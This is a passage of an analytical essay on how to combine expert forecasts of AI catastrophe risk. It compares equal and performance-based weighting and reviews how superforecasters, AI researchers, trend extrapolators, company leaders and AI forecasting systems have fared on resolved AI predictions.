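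Research on combining forecasts gives equal weights mixed support. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends starting with them and departing from them when the organiser knows the field well. Andreas Graefe reanalysed a study meant to show the usefulness of weighting forecasting models by their past performance, and found that for US presidential elections this method's error was 31% higher than that of the simple average. But Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights and found that two beat the simple average. The last two studies weighted forecasting methods, which can build up long records on the same task, whereas experts on AI catastrophe have no such record.

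Averaging is also limited because it cancels only the errors that people don't share. If twenty experts each have a typical error of 1 and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 0.22. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.72, and adding more experts with the same correlation can't bring it below about 0.71. This matters for AI risk because risk theorists have mostly read the same arguments and superforecasters have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so shared errors are likely in both groups.

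### Clemen's challenge and the 2015 exchange

Robert Clemen found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of 14 studies, and he challenged Cooke to show that the weights help on questions that weren't used to set them. Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund that stock-market gurus never seem able to beat. Cooke answered that a skilled winemaker can blend grapes into an excellent wine, but nobody would expect to improve that wine by mixing bottles.

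Cooke checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but proposed a test closer to how organisers use the weights. He took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each and split each study's questions in half. He used one half to set the weights and the other to score the experts' pooled answers, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

That is decent evidence, though a little weaker than Cooke suggests. The probability of 20 or more wins by luck is about 0.005, not the 0.0012 he gives, which is the probability of 21 or more. Even the 0.005 assumes that the two halves of a study are independent, although the same experts answered both. The wins also depend on including informativeness in the score. On statistical accuracy alone, Cooke's published scores give performance weighting 13 wins, 7 losses and 6 ties, and luck would produce at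 least 13 wins in 20 untied comparisons about 13% of the time. In one of the losses, the performance-weighted pool scored 0.0001 and the equally weighted pool 0.11.

The larger cross-validation studies that followed were more favourable to performance weighting. In a 2015 reply also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Cooke complained that Bolger and Rowe had evaluated the Classical Model without using the extensive performance data already public. Robert Winkler, whose 1983 results had favoured some forms of weighting, commented in the same issue with *Equal Versus Differential Weighting in Combining Forecasts* (2015). Bolger and Rowe put the main demand of their rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), in its subtitle: "only experimental evidence" will determine whether differential weighting is useful.

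The demand is reasonable because Cooke's database comes from commissioned studies, in which the same organisers usually recruited the experts, wrote the seed questions and applied the method. An experiment could randomly assign panels to different weighting schemes and score them on questions that someone else chose.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested a similar approach with language models in place of people. It pooled several models' answers using weights from seed questions, and included tests with deliberately unreliable models. Cooke-style weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not the best on every measure. They helped most when a model was unreliable only in certain subjects, because its weight could fall in those subjects and stay high in others. The seed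 questions covered the same subjects as the questions that followed, which an AI risk panel can't arrange. The result therefore supports Cooke's view that weighting can work, but leaves open whether it would work for such a panel.

### Choosing the panel also sets the weights

Equal weighting is less neutral than it looks, because the organisers choose whom to invite even though they don't judge who is better. Suppose every sceptic says 0.12%, every worried expert says 20%, and an organiser recruits twenty people.

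| Panel | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 sceptics, 5 worried | 5.1% | 0.12% | 0.45% |
| 5 sceptics, 15 worried | 15.0% | 20% | 6.2% |

The average triples between the two rows, even though nobody on the panel has changed their mind. The median changes by a factor of 167 because it follows the majority. The last column shows the geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms and converting back. This gives very low estimates more influence than they have in an ordinary average. All three methods count every person equally, so "equal weights" doesn't specify which one to use. Even with ten people on each side, the average is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%.

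Armstrong recommends dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging (a trimmed mean) when there are five or more. On the first panel, trimming a quarter of the forecasts from each end would remove all five worried experts and leave a pooled estimate of 0.12%.

An organiser could give each group the same total weight, however many members it has, but people would then dispute what counts as a group. Counting sceptical forecasters and sceptical economists separately makes three groups, which average 6.7%, while combining them makes two, which average 10%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds "no empirical basis" for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters, since it is unclear whether knowledge of the field or skill at forecasting matters more. Even if that supports equal weights, it doesn't tell an organiser whether to give them to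 people or to groups.

Recruitment rules in real studies have the same effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, people needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI lab, safety organisation or policy think tank, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These criteria are sensible for finding people who know the subject, but they also favour people who thought AI risk important enough to work on. A superforecaster with an excellent record but no such job or contributions would not qualify.

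Supporters also say that equal weights are hard to game, which is partly true. Experts can't gain influence by preparing for a calibration test, because equal weighting doesn't use one. But on a panel of twenty, a worried expert who answers 100% instead of 20% raises the average by four percentage points. Using the median limits the effect of such exaggeration, although campaigners then have even more reason to get their allies onto the panel.

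### How recent AI studies combine their experts

The Forecasting Research Institute usually reports a separate median for each group, such as experts and superforecasters. Each person counts once within their group, and readers can see how far apart the groups are. The institute also published separate medians for the top scorers in its 2022 tournament, but it didn't use the scores to weight a combined estimate.

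The nonprofit SaferAI does combine its experts' estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* follows the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group and revise them, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. The experts also get simple calibration exercises, but only as practice.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to attacks that use AI. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, their chance of success at each step and the resulting damage in one ransomware scenario. To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, with equal probability, and draws a full set of values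 from that person's estimates. Each expert therefore supplies about a ninth of the final distribution. An advantage of this method is that it never mixes one expert's number of attackers with another's estimate of the damage.

Equal weighting also gives careless answers full weight. One estimate was three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. In another case, an expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability, although the levels ran from easy tasks to hard ones. A few very high values skewed the combined estimate of total risk so much that its mean lay above the middle half of the distribution. Equal weighting includes no check on whether the experts who gave those values had earned that influence.

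Murray and colleagues measured whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8. These are some evidence of self-awareness but not of accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong, and they did not affect the weights. The closest thing to a seed question in SaferAI's work was a check on one outside reviewer. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent for review, and the reviewer objected to all three.

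Ten seed questions would have lengthened each expert's task by only about a fifth, since each already gave around fifty estimates per round. Finding suitable questions is harder because few real incidents can be traced clearly to AI. SaferAI hopes to register predictions in advance about studies that measure how much AI helps attackers, and the results could later serve as seeds.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed taking estimates from specialists, superforecasters or language models playing the part of experts. Some participants thought that good generalists could compete with specialists on certain questions, but others doubted that this would extend to technical ones, such as how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. The list of research priorities includes using superforecasters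 alongside or instead of specialists, but not scoring either group on seed questions and weighting them by the results.

Calibration weighting of AI risk experts remains a proposal. Neither the institute's panels nor SaferAI's risk models used seed scores as weights, and the workshop report doesn't propose doing so.

### When the average is nobody's view

In *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, a contribution to the *Risk Analysis* exchange, Morgan (2015) objected to both sides. Morgan shared some of Bolger and Rowe's doubts about seed questions but rejected their claim that policymaking commonly needs a single estimate. Policymakers do want one, as Senator Muskie did when he wished for a "one-handed scientist", but Morgan thinks they shouldn't "hide behind some mathematical procedure that masks important disagreements".

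Morgan gives the example of a survey in which ocean scientists estimated the probability that global warming would shut down the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north. When experts hold different models of how such a system behaves, their average may describe a world none of them believes in. Bolger and Rowe had conceded this exception in a footnote, along with a second one for estimates that feed into a strongly non-linear model.

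Averaging 0.12% and 20% fits Morgan's description well. The result, about 10%, is more than eighty times the sceptics' figure and half the worried group's. A reader who saw only the 10% might picture a panel of moderately concerned people.

The non-linear exception applies too. Suppose one model of AI implies no risk of catastrophe, another implies a 20% risk every decade, and we think they are equally likely to be right. If we average the rates first, we get a 10% risk per decade and a 35% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century. But the first model gives a 100% chance of avoiding it and the second gives 11%, so the correct answer is their average, about 55%.

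Still, an estimate can be useful even if nobody on the panel holds it. A government that has to act now, and thinks the sceptics and the worried experts are equally likely to be right, should act as though the risk were about 10%. The average becomes misleading when the government has a better option than acting on it. If doctors disagree about whether an infection is viral or bacterial, the patient would rather know that than get a treatment halfway between the two, because a laboratory test might settle the question. In the same way, officials who see 0.12% and 20% side by side can ask what evidence would favour one view over the other.

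Some decisions don't need a pooled figure. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of damage and still rank the possible safety measures in the same order. They consider disagreement between models informative because it shows which assumptions matter most. But they also look favourably on averaging models with weights that reflect predictive skill, as weather forecasters do, so even people who want to keep disagreement visible may end up using weights.

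Agreement on a ranking doesn't help when a decision depends on how large the risk is. If a measure is worth its cost at a 10% risk but not at 0.12%, someone has to decide how much weight to give each group's estimate. Without a published pooled estimate, an official will make that decision privately. The better response to Morgan is to publish the separate estimates first, then any pooled estimate with its weights stated.

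### Reporting belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that part of the disagreement comes from asking for a single probability. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of one star. The "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. Judging by the sides you have seen, you might put the probability at 1/3.

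For AI risk, Lohn proposes that each expert divide 100% among confidence that a catastrophe will happen (C), confidence that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and the implied probability is C/(C + N). People with very different probabilities can therefore have the same belief. If a sceptic answers 0.06%, 49.94% and 50% for C, N and I, the implied probability is 0.12%. If a worried expert answers 0.06%, 0.24% and 99.7%, it is 20%. They disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe.

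Nobody knows whether real experts would answer like this. Lohn notes that the sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 study also disagreed about the case for catastrophe, since only the worried group put much weight on the precedent of more intelligent species driving others extinct. Asking the extra questions would at least show where experts disagree, which is what Morgan wants policymakers to see.

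The proposal works less well for producing a combined figure. Lohn describes two rules for combining independent experts, named after Arthur Dempster and Ronald Yager. Yager's rule counts conflict between experts as ignorance, while Dempster's removes it and scales up what is left. Applied to 0.12% and 20%, the rules give very different results depending on what the experts meant by the remaining 99.88% and 80%.

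| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 20.1% | 100% |
| Confidence in no catastrophe | Yager | 0.02% | 20.1% |
| Confidence in no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.03% | 0.03% |

In the last row, the combined figure is lower than either expert's because Dempster's rule treats the two experts as separate pieces of evidence, and both think a catastrophe is unlikely. For experts who have studied the same evidence, as most AI experts have, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling instead. With equal weights and no ignorance, this is the geometric mean of odds, which gives 1.7%.

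Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results, and that experts have had less practice at estimating belief and plausibility than probability. The method also allows unequal weights. An analyst who considers an expert only 30% reliable can multiply C and N by 0.3 and move the rest into ignorance, so that 20%, 80% and 0% become 6%, 24% and 70%. A score on seed questions would be an obvious way to set the 30%.

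## Which experts the record on AI would favour

To set that 30%, or any other weight, from a track record, organisers need forecasts about AI whose outcomes are known. By late 2026 they have plenty, but different organisations have asked different people different questions, so the results don't produce a single ranking.

### Three claims to more weight

Generalist forecasters have the best evidence that their skill lasts. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the tournament showed that organisers who track accuracy can identify people who forecast much better than the rest. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* examined how early in a competition this becomes possible. Psychometric tests were useful when forecasters had little track record,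 but past accuracy became the stronger predictor as results came in, and it also produced useful performance weights. The generalists' claim to weight on AI depends on whether their skill at forecasting events such as elections and wars carries over to AI.

Trend extrapolators are arguing for a method. Several measures of AI progress have grown at a fairly steady rate for years, so someone who extends the trend can forecast well without knowing why it is steady. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half of the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time at about 210 days.

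Machine-learning engineers see what AI systems can do before the public does, and they know which techniques their colleagues plan to try next. But engineers may expect slow progress because they spend all day on what doesn't work yet, or prefer to believe progress will be fast if they own shares in an AI company.

### The 2022 tournament three years later

Superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which makes it the cleanest comparison of the two. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far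 worse, with a score 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, at about the 3rd percentile.

On AI, the superforecasters did worse than the specialists. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
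| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose a panel organiser treats each group as one forecaster, starts them with equal weights, and multiplies each weight by the probability that the forecaster gave to each outcome, as a Bayesian would to update on whom to trust. The experts then lead by about 65 to 1 and get more than 98% of the weight. But all four outcomes followed from the same rapid improvement in language models. If the organiser counts them as one typical-sized surprise, the experts lead by only 2.8 to 1 and get 74%.

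The experts may have done better because they understood AI, or because specialists expect a lot of progress in their own field and AI happened to progress a lot. The climate questions somewhat support the second explanation. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the true figure was 0.01. The climate experts were not the same people as the AI experts, so their errors prove nothing about the AI experts. Still, optimists will score well on seed questions about a fast-moving technology whether or not they understand it.

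Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. This is weaker evidence in favour of trend extrapolators than it seems. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts "no war", for example, scores well until a war starts. The finding also isn't specific to AI, where assuming no change would have been a terrible way to forecast benchmark scores.

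Pooling forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The pooled forecasts still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

In an earlier experiment, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores that were too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes Steinhardt as saying that the true score on MATH landed in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The 2022 tournament also used MATH, so the two results partly reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress on that benchmark.

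### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 people did. They were not representative of AI experts. About 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

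Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
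| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which most of the scores changed a lot. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes the forecasters as bullish on RE-Bench because they expected AI to close most of the gap with the best human performance within a year. They were almost exactly right. The outcome was above the median forecast on five of the seven measures. At least that many would be above it by chance about 23% of the time, so the group had no clear bias towards predicting slow progress.

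The forecasters' biggest error was underestimating revenue, partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure relied on an outdated OpenAI number from August 2024. But Epoch AI calculates that even if they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed threefold annual growth, the highest rate most of them seemed to have in mind, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

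AI Digest also asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its models' official risk ratings, which matter more to an AI risk panel than benchmark scores do. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and 65% for autonomy. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%. All three ratings rose. Many forecasters had doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts had made a similar mistake in another study. Three yes-or-no results can't show whether anyone is well calibrated, since events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often, but these results suggest that people who forecast benchmarks well may find AI's dangers harder to forecast.

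AI Digest's readers may have done better than the tournament's superforecasters without being better forecasters. The readers were forecasting one year ahead, rather than up to three, and they made their forecasts after ChatGPT had shown how quickly language models could improve. The superforecasters made theirs before its release.

### Which trend to extend

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20. Progress had recently been faster, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR had already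 estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, which made the January forecast look much too conservative.

The difficulty is that one set of data contains several trends. Greenblatt gives three doubling times for the same measure, depending on the period. Extending each of them for a year from five hours gives these forecasts:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Time horizon a year later |
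|---|---|---|
| Long run | 210 days | 17 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 20 hours |
| 2025 up to August | 135 days | 33 hours |

Three people could all call themselves trend extrapolators, use the same chart and still make forecasts that differ by a factor of two after one year. Checking who was right is also hard, because METR's tasks had become too easy for the newest models and the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. An organiser who used such an estimate as the answer to a seed question would be scoring experts against a number almost as uncertain as their forecasts.

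Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, describes the same problem in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd often put forecasts halfway between the long-run trend and the faster trend that began in 2024, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Todd had also failed to appreciate that, on an exponential curve, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

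Forecasts based on trends can also be too high. AI Digest's forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, partly because they expected rapid gains to continue until scores neared the maximum. A few people predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, about the highest average its tasks allow. According to an analysis that Open Philanthropy published, participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in AI publications, and to a lesser extent in economic indicators.

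The most serious challenge to the extrapolators is that their trends may not reflect how much real work AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares benchmark time horizons with data on the tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, estimates in line with the benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the trajectory in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam adds that the gap has been growing. So an expert could forecast METR's chart perfectly and still be badly wrong about how much work AI can do in an office, where tasks are messier. Extrapolators could therefore get most of the weight if an organiser asks about the chart, but almost none if the questions are about office work.

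### What machine-learning researchers expected

The longest record for machine-learning researchers comes from a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the organisation's *FAQ*. In the first round, 352 researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which looked back at the forecasts after the release of ChatGPT, found it hard to avoid concluding that the researchers as a group had got the pace of progress "just right".

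A later round contains one of the worst misses on record. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, roughly thirty years away. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, as Todd recounts.

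That result barely counts against machine-learning researchers, because hardly anyone else did better. When LEAP put a similar question to its panel in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. This was more optimistic than the survey, but the panel answered later and "substantially help" is an easier standard. For 2027, the median expert gave only 10%, superforecasters gave similar answers, and Todd gave 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

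A seed question on this subject would therefore do little to separate the groups. It would favour a handful of individuals who expected very fast progress in mathematics, and the Classical Model's optimised weights could give those few people most of the influence on a panel. We would also learn little about engineers at the leading AI companies, because the survey's respondents publish at conferences and many people who build the largest systems publish little.

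### LEAP's first results

LEAP should eventually settle more of this question, and some of its forecasts can already be checked. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

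A reader pointed out in a comment that the hard set had only 15 problems, so a few more correct answers can sound like five years of progress in a few weeks. The median expert had in effect predicted two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Earlier models had together solved three different problems, though none had solved more than one.

Todd lists other forecasts that AI has exceeded. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but they used it for 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

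Lists like this one make the errors look more one-sided than they are. A forecast for December can prove too low in July, but it can't prove too high until December, so most forecasts that people can grade early will be underestimates. Some forecasters predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Those forecasts have held up, as Todd acknowledges, but they get much less attention.

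Forecasts also vary widely within each group. In the first LEAP surveys, about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure. If organisers had used that question as a seed, some superforecasters might have earned some of the best scores, even though their group is known for underestimating AI.

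### How the groups have moved

That reputation is also becoming outdated. In the December 2025 survey, when experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts still usually expected more progress. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on AGI and eight-hour software tasks.

The spring survey also repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much but stayed below the experts'.

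Even the new forecasts may be too cautious. In the same survey, the median superforecaster predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest task AI would complete with 80% reliability would be 3.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

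An organiser who set weights in 2026 using scores from the 2022 tournament would mark superforecasters down for views that many of them have since dropped. Changing one's mind when the evidence changes is a large part of good generalist forecasting, and a one-time test doesn't measure it. But panellists forecasting catastrophe by 2100 also give an answer that nobody can correct with new evidence for years, so how accurate people were before the evidence came in may matter more than how quickly they caught up.

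### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd compares these groups with two others that seldom sit on expert panels: the leaders of AI companies and the *AI 2027* forecasters. In Todd's ranking for the 18 months up to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

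This is an informed judgment by someone who took part in some of the forecasting, not a formal score. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and the findings suit the view Todd had publicly argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. But Todd also reports the forecasts that went wrong, including the one on mathematics.

Company leaders look much worse under a stricter grading rule. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The misses included predictions by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that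 AI would make radiologists obsolete is also on the list. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably among the least careful, and five is a tiny sample. Still, the results depend heavily on the rule. A prediction that comes true six months late is nearly right under Todd's approach, but the ledger counts it as wrong.

The Classical Model couldn't score most of these statements, because public promises don't include 5% and 95% quantiles. Company leaders would have to take the test like everyone else, and they might be more cautious when scored than when speaking to investors.

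*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains far more numbers. It is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its writers belong to two of the four kinds of expert described earlier, because they extrapolate measured trends and also expect a rapid jump in capability once AI improves itself. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on their quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. At that pace, a change that the scenario expected within 12 months would take 16 months. Todd puts the pace at 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

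The individual results are more uneven than the average suggests. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, even though it forecast unusually fast progress. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, and by September 2026 Anthropic's was about $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company.

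The overall grade also depends on choices that the authors made after the event. They first averaged within categories such as revenue or computing power. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% in February, or 84% with the median, though they think this is a worse measure. For METR's time horizon, they found that progress was at 66% of their forecast when compared with their published curve, which contained an error, and slightly ahead of it when compared with a central trajectory from their model. Outsiders grading the same forecast might have used the published curve. Organisers can avoid such arguments by having experts submit their quantiles in advance and having somebody else score them.

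The scenario was also meant to describe its authors' most likely future, and their most likely date for fast progress was earlier than their median date. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario is therefore roughly what they should have expected, and it doesn't show that their probabilities were miscalibrated.

### AI systems as forecasters

An organiser could also skip the arguments over human experts and give some of the weight to an AI system. In October 2025 it was still unclear when this would become reasonable. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger noted in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that Nate Silver expected AI to take 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

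By July 2026, AI systems seemed to have matched superforecasters on at least one benchmark, ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It combines "dataset" questions, generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict, with "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and concern events in the news. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions.

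The p-values for the hypothesis of equal accuracy were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data therefore don't show a difference in accuracy, though one may exist.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024, and the institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts from two years later. The company's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little updating, although their accuracy normally comes from discussion and updating. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of them had said that AI does best on questions with plenty of data and that AI developers get several attempts while the humans had one.

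Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend superforecasters, but its points about the comparison are sound. The institute had acknowledged that the human forecasts were old, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also objects that systems answering market questions can see the current price, which is already a good forecast. The company cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line*, a critique of ForecastBench, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This objection matters more for AI risk than the previous one because, if a system gets its accuracy by copying the market, it will have nothing comparable to copy when asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

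Metaculus runs a more current test, with new human forecasts each season. Its professional forecasters were well ahead in 2025, when the AI team scored −20.0 points per question against them in the second quarter (zero would be a tie). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team's score rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

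Other competitions have had similar results. AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close.

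Together, these results are good evidence that the best AI systems roughly match the best human generalists on ordinary short-run questions. Metaculus's result is the most convincing because the humans and the AI systems answered during the same season.

In Metaculus's comparison, a team of the ten most accurate bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274, weighted equally, scored −12.08. Some of that difference may come from hindsight, if Metaculus chose the ten using the same questions on which it compared them with the professionals. But a gap of nearly 12 points suggests that equal weighting can fail badly when anyone may enter and many entrants forecast poorly.

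AI systems would suit calibration weighting in one respect. They can answer thousands of seed questions, so organisers could measure their accuracy much more precisely than that of a professor who has time for ten. But developers replace models every few months, and each new version starts without a record. It is also unclear whether success on ordinary questions extends to unusual ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still need to test, and much of the debate about AI risk is conditional, for example on how fast AI advances before 2030. Some people would also object to giving AI systems a say in judging how dangerous AI is, however accurate the systems were.

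### Who would gain from each type of question

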